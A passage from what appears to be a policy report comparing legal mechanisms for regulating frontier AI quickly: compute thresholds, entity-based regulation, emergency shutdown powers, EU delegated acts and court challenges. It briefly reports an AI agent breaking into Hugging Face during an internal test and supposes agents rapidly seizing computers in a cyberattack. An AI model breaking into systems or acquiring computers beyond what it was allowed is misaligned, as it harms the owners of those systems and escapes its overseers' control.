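American states provide some evidence that ordinary legislation can produce consistent rules. New York's RAISE Act originally covered distilled models and set a minimum training cost of $100 million. Amendments in March 2026 replaced both provisions with California's wording, according to Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an article for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank. Illinois has also adopted California's definition. If an agency in each state could change the numerical threshold in its definition, the definitions might soon differ again.

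But ordinary legislation can surprise companies too. The EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems only weeks before most were due to apply, which put companies that had prepared on time at a disadvantage. Even a fixed threshold can come to cover more developers as their training runs grow. A developer whose largest run is half the threshold will pass it in six months if its runs grow fourfold a year.

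Officials may also improvise if no law gives them a fast procedure, as the Commerce Department did with export law in June 2026. Companies could have prepared more easily for a fast power written into law with public criteria. The need for predictability is therefore a good reason to publish criteria and announce threshold changes well ahead, but a weak argument against having a fast power.

### Regulating companies instead of models

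If a law regulates the wrong thing, updating it every month won't help much. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that laws on frontier AI should cover large developers instead of particular models. They call this entity-based regulation.

Their main example is OpenAI's reasoning model o1, which came out in September 2024 with a smaller version, o1-mini. The smaller model was better at coding and mathematics than many leading models of the time, yet its training almost certainly took fewer than the 10^26 operations set as the threshold in California's SB 1047, so the threshold would not have covered it.

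Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that even an expert agency could keep such a threshold current, because it would also have to keep redefining what counts as training. Training runs often fail and restart from a saved copy, so the agency would have to decide whether to count the repeated work. It would need another rule for models that continue to learn after release. If a regulated model helped invent a more efficient design, the agency would have to decide whether the law covered new models using that design, regardless of how much computation their training took.

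Different states might answer such questions differently, and companies could arrange their training to stay just below the threshold. Regulators might then have to audit training in detail without making anyone safer.

Ball (2025) points out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that developers also change their models almost weekly. This often makes it unclear when an old model has become a new one, and a threshold that adjusts automatically doesn't solve that problem.

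Some dangers come from a developer's conduct or from a combination of its models, rather than from any single model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a secret training method, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan also imagine a company with a highly capable agent that knows nothing about making biological weapons and a much weaker model that knows how to make them. The main danger would come from using the two together, and a rule that assesses each model separately could miss it.

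Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks. Regulators can approve drugs one at a time because what a manufacturer does after a drug leaves the factory rarely makes that drug more dangerous. But a failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight, so regulators supervise the whole firm. AI developers similarly keep running and changing their models after release.

Their sample law covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. Because planned spending counts, the law would cover a fast-growing company sooner than the AI Kill Switch Act would, since that bill's threshold depends only on the previous year's revenue. Covered companies might have to report regularly on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies they had found, whether or not they had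 released a new model. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave the exact duties open, with options ranging from simple disclosure to supervision as strict as that of nuclear power plants.

Legislators could probably keep a spending threshold up to date themselves, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models and non-specialists can follow spending more easily. If a company's research spending doubled every year, it would grow fourfold in two years, while the largest training runs would grow 16- to 25-fold. Legislators would still need to change the dollar figure, but less often than a threshold based on the size of training runs.

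Companies might try to avoid the threshold by splitting their spending among subsidiaries. Banking and labour law already have tests for when to treat connected companies as one. With so few companies at the frontier, this would also be easy to notice.

Small companies with dangerous models are a more serious problem. Ball expects any costly capability to become about ten times cheaper within a year. If that applied to development costs, a capability that costs $1 billion to develop today would cost $10 million in two years, far below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that entity-based regulation might not be enough if dangerous capabilities spread this widely, and say they have no very good answer for developers behind the frontier. They would still want special rules for the leading companies and heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure.

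Ball also doubts that a single government regulator could adapt quickly enough. Ball proposes instead that government-authorised private bodies certify developers that meet a high standard of care. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm that their users cause. The private bodies could try different methods and update them without waiting for a legislature. But certification would be voluntary, so the most careless developers might stay out. Competing bodies might also attract clients by being lenient, although the proposal includes safeguards against this.

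Entity-based regulation could replace frequent updates to a compute threshold, because it settles which companies have duties. But somebody still has to decide, sometimes within hours, whether a test result calls for better security or a shutdown.

### A definition based on capability

Maldonado also thinks computation is a poor measure, but would use capability instead. The Biden administration chose 10^26 operations when no model on the market had reached that level, and Maldonado sees no strong technical basis for the number. Two equally capable models can be subject to different legal requirements just because one took more computation to train.

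Maldonado wants Congress to have CAISI define frontier models by the capabilities that matter for serious risks. CAISI would consult industry and update the definition regularly. Delegating a capability-based definition would give officials more influence than a fixed threshold does.

Ball and Ramakrishnan object that a legal trigger based on dangerous capabilities gives developers a reason not to look for them or not to tell anyone what they find. Researchers also disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them. Some properties may appear during training, when they are hardest to assess.

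A law could combine the two approaches. Congress could use company spending to decide who must test models and report the results, and CAISI could use the results to decide which models need extra safeguards. Developers would still have a reason to hide bad results, but they couldn't legally avoid testing. Ordinary legislation could handle the spending threshold, which would rarely change, but an agency would need to handle the capability standard.

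### Acting on thin evidence

Officials who act within days usually have few tests to rely on. Suppose 10% of the warnings they receive concern a dangerous model, and a quick test flags 90% of the dangerous models but also 20% of the harmless ones. Out of 100 warnings, the test would flag nine dangerous models and 18 harmless ones, so if officials acted on every positive result, two out of three orders would be mistakes. If they acted only when a second, independent and equally accurate test was also positive, they would restrict about eight dangerous models and four harmless ones, so about two out of three orders would be right.

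Sceptics see this as a reason to wait for a second test, but waiting leaves all the real dangers unrestricted until then, and requiring two positive results misses one more of them than requiring one. Officials could instead impose a short restriction after the first test and lift it if the second is negative. This limits the harm from a mistaken restriction, although a company may permanently lose customers during even a short shutdown.

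How long officials can safely wait depends on how quickly AI changes society. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast AI transforms society. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years. In an earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor class AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to spread.

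Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended work. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading agents produced.

On this view, passing a law slowly does less harm than the capability figures suggest. If AI's effect on employment doubled every year, for example, it would grow fourfold during a 24-month delay, compared with 64-fold for the task horizon.

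The argument from slow adoption is much weaker for misuse and accidents. A criminal with a capable hacking agent doesn't have to wait for organisations to change how they work. Accidents can also happen before a system is released, as when an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face during an internal test in July 2026. Slow adoption therefore gives legislators more time to write rules on jobs or medicine than on hacking or weapons.

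Kapoor and colleagues value existing institutions as a source of stability but think they need serious reform. They want resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, to become central to managing AI risks. Resilience can also give officials more time. If a hospital can keep working from backups during an attack, the government can spend longer checking the evidence before it shuts down a model.

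### How governments have used emergency powers

A temporary restriction is a good response to limited evidence only if it ends. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 lets an American president activate special powers in other laws by declaring an emergency. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* explains that these declarations expire after a year by default, but the president can renew them without a vote in Congress.

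Many US national emergencies have lasted for decades. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) lists 91 declarations up to 24 June 2026. At least 47 were still in force, and 24 of those were more than ten years old. President Carter declared the oldest in November 1979, during the Iran hostage crisis.

Most of these emergencies support sanctions against foreign governments or groups, so their age doesn't prove that presidents have misused them. But presidents can put an old declaration to new uses. President Obama declared an emergency over foreign hacking in April 2015, and the Brennan Center lists President Biden's October 2023 order on AI among the later amendments to that declaration.

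Congress finds it hard to end an emergency. The 1976 law let it do so without the president's signature, but a 1983 Supreme Court ruling made that unconstitutional. Congress now needs a two-thirds majority to override a veto, according to *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026). NOTUS reports that Congress has succeeded in ending an emergency only once. That was the Covid emergency, which the Biden administration was already about to end.

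Diamond also argues that presidents increasingly use emergencies for ordinary policy. President Trump issued about as many emergency orders in the first year of his second term as any recent predecessor did in an entire presidency, excluding orders under the main sanctions law. The count covers only orders that contain the word "emergency" or "emergencies", so it probably misses some.

One of those orders declared an energy emergency in January 2025, on the grounds that the country produced too little energy. Federal agencies used it to keep coal plants open and reduce environmental reviews, while the administration tried to block wind power. Diamond, who works for an environmental law organisation, concludes that the order's real purpose was to promote fossil fuels without going through Congress.

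Research on other countries also gives reasons for caution. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) examined 853 emergency declarations and identified 115 as unlawful, about one in seven. Autocracies were more likely than democracies to break their constitutions. Declarations were also more likely to be unconstitutional where a second chamber of parliament had to approve them. This may be because governments ignored a requirement that was hard to meet, or simply because the extra requirement gave them one more rule that they could break.

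Emergencies are also associated with democratic decline. *Autocratization by Decree* (2020), a study of 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016, found that they were 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. A yearly risk of 4% would therefore become 7%. Some of this difference may arise because countries already in trouble declare more emergencies.

Giving the executive more power doesn't reliably produce better results, either. In natural disasters between 1990 and 2011, countries whose constitutions gave the executive greater emergency powers had more deaths for a given number of people affected. This is a correlation across countries, so other differences between them may explain part of it.

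Written limits still seem to influence governments. *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2018) found that constitutional rules affect when governments declare emergencies and constrain even governments that took power in military coups. Careful drafting is therefore worthwhile, although it can't prevent every abuse.

An order to shut down one AI model is much narrower than a state of emergency that suspends civil rights, so these studies can't predict how often officials would misuse a power over AI. But the American record shows that an expiry date achieves little if the official who holds the power can also extend it.

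### Comparing the safeguards

The four legal powers over AI in the table have very different safeguards. Two of the powers, those in the AI Kill Switch Act and Alex Sobel's British amendment, are only proposals.

| | EU delegated act on thresholds | AI Kill Switch Act | Sobel amendment | June 2026 letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | European Commission | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting two other officials | A British minister | US Commerce Department |
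| What they must find | The thresholds no longer reflect the state of the art | A covered incident has occurred | Reasonable grounds to believe that AI contributed to a compromise posing a catastrophic risk | For one of its two legal bases, an unacceptable risk of use by foreign military intelligence |
| Publication | The EU's official journal | None required, but the Secretary reports to Congress | Ministers explain a shutdown to Parliament within seven days | None; the letter was private |
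| When it ends | When the Commission or legislators change it | No set date | Depends on ministers' regulations | No set date; the department withdrew it after 18 days |
| Can legislators block it? | Yes, before it takes effect | Only by passing a new law | Parliament can usually reject regulations, but not single orders under them | Only by passing a new law |
| Review afterwards | EU courts | The Secretary within five days, then a federal appeals court | The High Court, for some enforcement measures | No appeal in the letter, but the company could apply for a licence |

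The delegated act gives legislators the most control, but they have at least three months to object, which is far too long in an emergency. The American bill lets the Secretary act at once. The report to Congress must name the company, list the actions ordered and include the finding that justified them, but the Secretary has no duty to publish it.

Some safeguards barely delay a first order. Officials have to work out their reasons anyway, so writing them down might take an extra hour. If an agent doubles the number of computers it controls every six hours, the number grows by about 12% in that hour. Officials can publish the order and their reasons a day or two later, leaving out details that would help attackers.

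An expiry date doesn't delay the first order. To be effective, it should require someone other than the issuing official to approve an extension. The ARTICLE ONE Act, which Congressman Steve Cohen and Republican Chip Roy reintroduced in August 2026, would apply this principle to national emergencies. They would lapse after 30 days unless Congress approved them, according to Cohen's office. Congress might approve them routinely, as it often does with expiring laws, but members would at least have to vote.

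A 30-day limit wouldn't have affected the June 2026 order, which lasted only 18 days. A duty to publish reasons within two days would have given outsiders a chance to challenge the evidence while the models were still offline. A law could also require officials to report within two weeks on whether other companies' models posed the same danger, which would make it harder to single out one company.

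Courts can review an order while it stays in force, so review doesn't slow the government down. But the company needs a quick answer. If the American bill gave the appeals court a deadline of, say, 14 days, it would shorten the harm from a mistaken order without delaying a justified one.

Requiring consultation and legislative consent before a rule takes effect causes delay. That delay is usually acceptable for a change to a compute threshold, since the task horizon grows by only about 19% in a month at the recent pace. In a fast-moving cyberattack, however, the number of compromised computers would grow by nearly 60% during even a four-hour wait for a second signature. Legislators can therefore keep their right to object before a threshold changes, but an emergency order should take effect immediately and lapse within weeks unless they approve it.

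## How much time each mechanism saves

In June 2026, the American government went from a warning to a shutdown of two AI models in about a day. The EU's AI Act began to bind developers of general-purpose models more than four years after it was proposed. Most legal responses to AI fall between these two in speed, and a mechanism that seems fast in theory isn't always faster in practice than an ordinary law.

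### Recorded durations

The table shows how long several legal responses took and how much the task horizon would grow in that time if it doubled every four months or, for comparison, every eight. Each row is a single case, not an average.

| Legal response | Start | End | Months | Growth if capability doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, until duties on general-purpose models applied | Proposal, 21 April 2021 | 2 August 2025 | 51.4 | about 7,400-fold | 86-fold |
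| The same duties, until the Commission could enforce them | Proposal, 21 April 2021 | 2 August 2026 | 63.4 | about 59,000-fold | 243-fold |
| Digital Omnibus, until it entered into force | Proposal, 19 November 2025 | 27 July 2026 | 8.2 | 4.1-fold | 2-fold |
| Digital Omnibus, until its new bans applied | Proposal, 19 November 2025 | 2 December 2026 | 12.4 | 8.6-fold | 2.9-fold |
| EU delegated act to update the compute threshold | Press report of the Commission's plans, 30 July 2025 | No update by late November 2026 | 15.8 so far | 15-fold so far | 3.9-fold so far |
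| US rule on reporting by AI developers, with public comment first | Executive order, October 2023 | Unfinished when President Trump revoked the order, January 2025 | 14.7 | 13-fold | 3.6-fold |
| US export control on satellite-image software, with public comment afterwards | Publication, January 2020 | Same day | 0 | none | none |
| US order to Anthropic | Amazon's warning, 11 June 2026 | Shutdown, 12 June 2026 | about a day | under 1% | under 1% |

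The figures for the AI Act are estimates for a delay of the same length at today's pace, but AI was improving more slowly when the Act was proposed in 2021. At the 196-day doubling time that METR (2026) gives for 2019 to 2025, the time horizon grew about 250-fold between the Act's proposal and its first duties.

Counting from the proposal also overstates how long the Act took to regulate general-purpose models. Parliament and the Council added the chapter on these models during the negotiations, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service. They agreed on the Act in December 2023, and the duties in that chapter applied 20 months later. The Commission could start fining developers for breaking the rules a year after that.

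### How an ordinary law passed in eight months

The Digital Omnibus is the best evidence that ordinary legislation on AI can be quick. The Commission published its proposal on 19 November 2025 (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline*, 2026). The Council settled its position on 13 March 2026 and Parliament on 26 March, so the two institutions took 127 of the 250 days to settle their positions.

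The Council of the European Union and Parliament negotiated for only seven more weeks. By 13 May the Council had promised in a letter to approve the agreed text, according to its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Parliament passed that text on 16 June. The legislators completed adoption on 8 July, and the law entered into force on 27 July, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

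The formal steps after the deal took 75 days. That is less than the three months Parliament and the Council normally have just to object to a delegated act.

The negotiators saved time by meeting informally, so Parliament had to vote on the final text only once. This left other members little influence at the end. Two political groups proposed 14 amendments, which members could vote on only if they first passed a procedural motion. Parliament adopted none of them.

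The Omnibus is also an easy case, because it mostly postponed duties and companies had nothing to build before it could take effect. Its bans on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, are a better guide to how quickly the EU can impose something new. They began to apply on 2 December 2026, just over a year after the Commission proposed the package.

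### Why the faster procedure finished later

The EU changed dozens of provisions by ordinary legislation while the Commission left one number, the compute threshold, unchanged. Bertuzzi reported that in April 2026, with the Omnibus well advanced, the Commission still hadn't committed to a new threshold. The Commission's website still gave the figure as 10^25 FLOP in late November. Uuk's newsletter of 24 November, which covers a meeting of the member states' AI Board six days earlier, mentions no update either.

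The Commission had technical advice. In early October 2025, its research centre published six reports on regulating general-purpose models, and their subjects included training-compute thresholds, according to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025). The Commission also had support from governments and experts.

The Commission could even have changed the threshold through the Omnibus, which moved faster. If it had proposed a new threshold there and legislators had accepted it, the change could have been in force by the end of July 2026. But Parliament and the Council would have been able to rewrite the number. Bertuzzi reported that in July 2025 the Commission preferred to keep the threshold separate from its wider simplification of digital rules, because it could change the number without them.

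The most likely explanation is that only the Omnibus had a deadline, which it met with six days to spare. LexisNexis notes that the Commission can choose when to adopt a measure of this kind if the law sets no date for it.

A delegated power may reduce the pressure to act, because legislators can leave the problem to the Commission. Two cases can't establish this, and the threshold may have been the harder decision, because postponing a duty relieves almost every company affected, while a new threshold requires the Commission to say which models no longer deserve special attention. But the two cases do show that delegation isn't always faster than legislation.

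Legislators can set a deadline for using a delegated power. The Omnibus, for example, gives the European Commission until 2 August 2027 to adopt delegated acts on high-risk products where the AI Act overlaps with other safety laws. This is still slow compared with the pace of AI. If the Commission uses all its time, the acts will take effect about 15 months after the Omnibus did, or 18 months if Parliament or the Council asks for longer. That is roughly twice as long as the legislators took to pass the Omnibus.

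### The legal minimum and the time actually taken

A legal procedure usually sets a time limit only for the final stage of making a rule. For an EU delegated act, the three-month objection period starts when the Commission adopts the text. Before that, officials have to gather evidence, consult national experts and agree on a draft, and Article 97 sets no time limit for these steps.

For the compute threshold, this earlier part has already lasted more than five times as long as the normal objection period. The AI Board next meets in early March 2027. If the Commission waited until then to consult it and adopted a threshold immediately afterwards, the change would take effect in June, over 22 months after the plans became public. The task horizon would grow about 45-fold in that time.

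Shortening the formal objection period saves less than it seems to. Suppose officials take nine months to prepare a rule and legislators then have three months to object. Abolishing the objection period would cut the total by a quarter but remove the legislature's veto. Preparing the rule in six months instead would save as much time and keep the veto.

American agencies normally publish a draft rule, invite comments on it and then issue a final version. The Biden administration used this procedure for its reporting rule for AI developers. The rule would have required little of developers, yet the government still hadn't finished it when President Trump revoked the order behind it, almost 15 months after that order was issued. A slow procedure therefore also increases the risk that an election or a change of priorities will end the project before the rule is final.

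This experience also casts doubt on the deadline in the AI Kill Switch Act, which would give the cybersecurity agency CISA 90 days to write rules on shutting down AI systems. Those rules would be far more technical than the reporting rule. A legal deadline would help, but when an agency misses one, usually the only result is that the rules come late.

An agency can save time by issuing an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public comments on it. The Commerce Department did this with its 2020 control on software that analyses satellite images. There was no formal delay, but officials still needed time beforehand to describe the software precisely enough for companies to recognise it.

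The June 2026 letter to Anthropic didn't require even that work, because it was addressed to one company and didn't need a definition that fitted every developer. The time saved came from omitting the steps that would have let outsiders check the decision.

### What each mechanism would save

Suppose again that tests show AI agents have become much better at hacking, and the government wants developers to protect their models against theft. Measuring the new skill and announcing the result takes two months, and improving the security takes six. An ordinary law takes eight months, as the Omnibus did. A delegated act takes six, with three for drafting and three for objections.

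| Mechanism | Measuring | Deciding and giving legal force | Complying | Total | Growth if capability doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary law | 2 months | 8 months | 6 months | 16 months | 16-fold | 4-fold |
| Delegated act | 2 months | 6 months | 6 months | 14 months | 11-fold | 3.4-fold |
| Standby rule | 2 months | none | 6 months | 8 months | 4-fold | 2-fold |
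| Emergency order to switch a model off | 2 months | a day | hours | 2 months | 1.4-fold | 1.2-fold |

A delegated act saves only two months here. If Parliament or the Council extended the objection period to six months, the delegated act would take a month longer than the ordinary law. A delegated act saves much more time when the alternative is a slow statute. The AI Act took 39 months from proposal to entry into force, so a six-month delegated act would have saved nearly three years.

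The value of delegation thus depends on what the legislature would do without it. In a parliament that can pass an urgent amendment in eight months, delegation mainly gives legislators more time for other subjects. Where bills on AI rarely reach a vote, as in Congress in 2026, it may be the only way to change a rule.

A standby rule saves the full eight months of legislation if legislators passed it beforehand and leave it alone when the trigger is met. Developers who expect the trigger to be met might also finish some of the security work early.

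The emergency order is by far the fastest, but it takes the model away from users, whereas the other three mechanisms make the developer secure it. If the government wants users to have the model back, someone still has to do the engineering while the order is in force.

Sunset clauses aren't in the table because they don't speed up a first response. But the Omnibus suggests that a fixed date can make legislators finish on time, even when a duty starts on that date rather than ends.

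Better state capacity would reduce the times in the first column. If a prepared testing institute could measure the new skill in two weeks instead of two months, it would save six weeks under every mechanism. That is nearly as much as the delegated act saves over the ordinary law, and legislatures would not give up any control. Trained officials could also draft a rule faster, although the threshold case suggests that expertise doesn't help much if nobody is required to use it.

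### If AI improves half as fast

Doubling the doubling time *d* reduces each growth factor to its square root, since 2^(L/2d) is the square root of 2^(L/d). Growth during a short delay therefore depends much less on the pace of AI than growth during a long one. The growth factor falls from about 4 to 2 for the Omnibus, and from 7,400 to 86 for the AI Act's first duties. The doubling time doesn't change how the mechanisms rank, but a longer one makes ordinary legislation far easier to defend.

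If capability doubles every four months, only the standby rule and the emergency order allow no more than fourfold growth. If it doubles every eight months, the ordinary law also just meets that limit. If it doubles every two months, even the standby rule exceeds it, allowing 16-fold growth.

METR's long-run doubling time of 196 days falls between the two columns. At that pace, capability would grow 5.6-fold under the ordinary law, 4.5-fold under the delegated act and 2.4-fold under the standby rule. The case for standby rules therefore holds fairly well across the plausible range, but the case for a delegated act over a quick amendment is weak at every pace.

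The doubling time is uncertain partly because timing people on long tasks is expensive. As of January 2026, METR had done so for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest. It also found the trend somewhat sensitive to the choice of tasks. Naam compares benchmark forecasts with real work and finds an even wider gap for Google than for OpenAI. At 80% success, the horizon extrapolated from benchmark results is 41 times as long as the one in Google's own data, and the gap between such forecasts and practice is widening. If Naam is right, the eight-month column may be more accurate for most rules about work and the economy.

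An error in the horizon matters less than an error in its doubling time. ErnestScribbler found that counting people's failed attempts raises AI models' horizons by 28% to 47%. If horizons double every four months, models would have reached any given level about six to ten weeks earlier than the published figures imply. A trigger set at that level would fire late by the same amount, but horizons would still grow by the same factor during a given delay.

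### Delays that no law removes

Deciding took the most time in the EU's cases. About 32 of the AI Act's 51 months passed before Parliament and the Council agreed, and the Omnibus negotiators took 175 of 250 days to reach a deal. The compute threshold hasn't got past this step. For the American reporting rule, the slow part was turning the president's decision into a binding text.

Faster mechanisms shorten these two steps, but not noticing, complying or checking. In the example of the hacking agents, even if a government could legislate instantly, measurement and security work would still take eight months, and the task horizon would quadruple in that time.

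Noticing may get slower as models improve, because capabilities are becoming harder to measure, according to Kinniment and colleagues. A government can pay many people to attempt a long test task at once, but it can't make any single attempt shorter. It also can't respond to an incident that nobody has noticed, such as the Hugging Face breach in its first days.

Compliance was the slowest step in the June 2026 case, because Anthropic needed more than two weeks to build a better filter. Rebuilding a company's security takes months, and if a law demands it in three weeks, companies will mostly violate the law or withdraw their products.

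Companies sometimes can't comply with a law until they have the technical details. The EU's long-delayed first standard for high-risk AI covers only quality management, and the rest were still unfinished in October 2026, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service. The Commission hadn't yet requested any standards for general-purpose models. It refers developers to a code of practice instead, which was quicker to produce but doesn't give developers who follow it the legal presumption of compliance that a standard would.

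Companies can do some of this work before the law applies. Xinhua reports that more than 180 organisations had signed a voluntary code on the AI Act's transparency rules by the end of July 2026, days before those rules applied. A long and predictable legislative process gives companies time to prepare, so part of the delay is useful. An emergency order gives them no time to prepare, so a duty to have shutdown controls ready has to come years before anyone needs the order.

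Checking the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic was the slow step after the Hugging Face breach, since the Commission was still assessing them in early December. A larger evaluation unit could have assessed them faster, but it would not have shortened the time the companies took to reply.

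## Whether fast mechanisms survive in court

If a judge suspends a rule before developers have to obey it, the government may have to start again with a slower procedure, and the fast mechanism saves no time. The risk is greater in the United States, where judges can suspend a federal rule within days. In the EU, a lawsuit doesn't normally suspend a rule, so developers have to comply until the case ends, which often takes years.

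### What EU law reserves for legislators

Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets a law give the Commission power over the law's "non-essential elements". The law must define the aims, content, scope and duration of that power. Parliament and the Council must decide the essential elements themselves.

The treaty doesn't list the essential elements, so judges have had to develop a test. The leading case concerned rules for joint patrols at the EU's sea borders, which the Council adopted on 26 April 2010 using a power to add non-essential measures to the EU's border code. The rules let guards stop, search and seize ships and take the people on board to another country. Parliament sued, and the Court of Justice of the European Union annulled the rules in *European Parliament v Council of the European Union* (2012).

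The judges reasoned that legislators can't delegate political choices, and that deciding what border guards may do to people and ships is one because it requires weighing conflicting interests. They also found that the rules could interfere with fundamental rights seriously enough to require the legislature's involvement. Judges use objective factors to decide whether a provision is essential, so legislators can't make it non-essential just by calling it that. The case came under the procedure that preceded Article 290, but that procedure drew the same line between essential and non-essential elements.

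Parliament could have blocked the patrol rules before the Council adopted them but didn't, and the judges still let it sue. If the same applies under Article 290, a new compute threshold could face a challenge even after Parliament and the Council had let the objection period pass.

### Is the compute threshold essential?

No EU court has ruled on whether the Commission may change the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A challenger could argue that the threshold determines which developers have extra duties, and that raising it tenfold would exempt most of the models now above it. Whether the threshold should follow the frontier or stay at a fixed level of capability is also a political choice.

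But the Act's actual test is whether a model has high-impact capabilities. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) explains that exceeding the number only creates a presumption that a model has them, which a developer can contest. The legislators themselves chose the test, the duties and the penalties, and they named better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to amend the number. Requiring safety tests and reports also interferes with a company's rights much less than seizing a ship interferes with a passenger's. The number is therefore probably non-essential, though the test of high-impact capabilities is probably essential.

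On this reading, a court would mainly ask whether a new threshold still serves the test the legislators set. The Commission could defend the increase to 10^26 that Erben and colleagues recommend by showing that the models no longer covered are well behind the frontier. It would find it harder to defend lowering the threshold to keep covering models at a fixed level of capability, because the Act defines high impact by comparison with the most advanced models.

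### Two annulled delegated acts

Courts do annul delegated acts. In May 2013 the Commission adopted rules for energy labels on vacuum cleaners, based on tests with an empty dust container. The law behind the rules aimed to tell consumers how much energy a product consumes during use. In *Dyson Ltd v Commission* (2018), the General Court of the European Union considered this aim an essential element of the law and therefore annulled the rules. A comparable mistake in AI would be to test models' capabilities without the tools that customers normally give them.

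The other case concerned evidence. In October 2019 the Commission classified some powders of titanium dioxide, a white pigment, as suspected carcinogens. The General Court annulled the classification because the Commission had made a manifest error in judging a scientific study reliable. In *France v CWS Powder Coatings and Others* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union upheld the annulment because the expert committee had not considered all the relevant factors, but it also found that the General Court had gone too far by settling a scientific question itself. So EU judges probably wouldn't choose a compute threshold, but they would check how the Commission handled its evidence. For example, estimates of training compute based on benchmark scores can be off by a factor of two, so the Commission would need to explain why its conclusion holds despite such errors.

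| Rule | Adopted | Annulled | Time from adoption to annulment | Time in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea patrols | 26 April 2010 | 5 September 2012 | 28 months | About four years |
| Vacuum cleaner labels | 3 May 2013 | 8 November 2018 | 66 months | About 50 months before the ruling |
| Titanium dioxide | 4 October 2019 | 23 November 2022, upheld on 1 August 2025 | 38 months, or 70 including the appeal | About 46 months |

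All three rules applied for years. The judges kept the patrol rules in force until legislators replaced them in 2014. Companies had until 1 October 2021 to adapt to the titanium dioxide rules, according to Bergeson & Campbell, a law firm. The labelling duties ended only with the final judgment in August 2025, according to eco-INSTITUT (2025), a German testing laboratory.

An AI rule could serve its purpose long before a court annulled it. If the Commission updated its threshold every six months and a court took 38 months to annul one version, the Commission would have updated the threshold six times by then, and most of the models that version covered would be obsolete.

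Companies that obey an unlawful rule bear its cost. In 2021 the General Court rejected Dyson's claim for damages, and Dyson appealed to the Court of Justice of the European Union in *Dyson and Others v Commission*. A company can ask EU judges to suspend a rule immediately, but it must show serious and irreparable harm, and financial loss rarely qualifies.

Courts apply different tests to decisions about a single company. Under the Digital Services Act, online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have extra duties. The Commission designated the retailer Zalando as one of these platforms in April 2023. Zalando challenged the decision and lost in the General Court in September 2025, 28 months after the designation. That month, the court also annulled the supervision fees that the Commission had charged Meta and TikTok, because the Commission had set its method for counting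 users in individual decisions when it should have used a delegated act. The Commission could make the same mistake with AI if it set a general method for counting training computation in a decision designating one model.

### How much Congress can delegate

The American counterpart of Article 290 is the nondelegation doctrine, under which Congress can't hand its lawmaking power to anyone else. Congress can still delegate a decision if it provides an "intelligible principle" for making it. The Supreme Court has found that principle missing in only two cases, both in 1935. In one, *Panama Refining v. Ryan*, Congress had let the president ban certain oil shipments without stating when to do so or requiring any finding first.

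The most relevant recent case is *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, which the Supreme Court decided 6–3 in June 2025. Congress had told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to collect money from telecoms companies for a fund that subsidises phone and internet access. The statute contains no rate, and the FCC sets a new one every three months. The majority upheld this arrangement because Congress had described whom the fund should serve and had limited it to what was sufficient for that purpose. The majority didn't require Congress to set a maximum rate.

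An agency that updated an AI threshold every quarter would have a similar power. The law would need to state the threshold's purpose, such as covering models that could substantially help someone attack critical infrastructure. A law that let the agency choose any threshold "in the public interest" would be more likely to fail in court, particularly since three justices wanted a stricter test.

The FCC relies on a private company for the calculations behind its rate. The majority accepted this because the company only advises the FCC, which makes the decision. A statute could likewise use METR's measurements as evidence, but a public official should make the finding that gives them legal effect.

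Congress can't copy the EU's veto over delegated acts, because the Supreme Court's 1983 ruling in *INS v. Chadha* requires it to pass a law to block an agency's rule, and the president can veto that law. A statute could instead lawfully make each new threshold expire after six months unless Congress confirmed it, but Congress could then end an update by doing nothing.

State agencies have to satisfy their own state's constitution. In 1987 New York's highest court struck down smoking rules written by a state health council, partly because the council had weighed public health against business interests without guidance from the legislature. The office that oversees New York's RAISE Act would run the same risk if it tried to extend the Act to new kinds of company.

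### Why American courts accept triggers

Standby rules have the longest record of support in American courts. In *The Brig Aurora* (1813), the Supreme Court upheld the conditional revival of expired trade restrictions against Britain and France. Congress had provided that if one country stopped interfering with American shipping and the other didn't follow, the restrictions would return against the second. President Madison announced that France had complied, and the ban on British goods came back in 1811. The owner of a seized cargo objected that Congress had given the president its lawmaking power. The Court saw no reason why Congress couldn't revive a law conditionally.

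The finding that triggered the law was probably wrong. Madison had relied on a letter from the French government, and France went on seizing American ships. The ruling allows Congress to make a law depend on an official's finding, but it doesn't ensure that the finding will be correct.

In *Field v. Clark* (1892), the Court upheld a trigger that required more judgement. The president had to end duty-free imports of sugar, coffee and some other goods from countries whose tariffs on American products were "unequal and unreasonable". Congress had already set the rates that would then apply.

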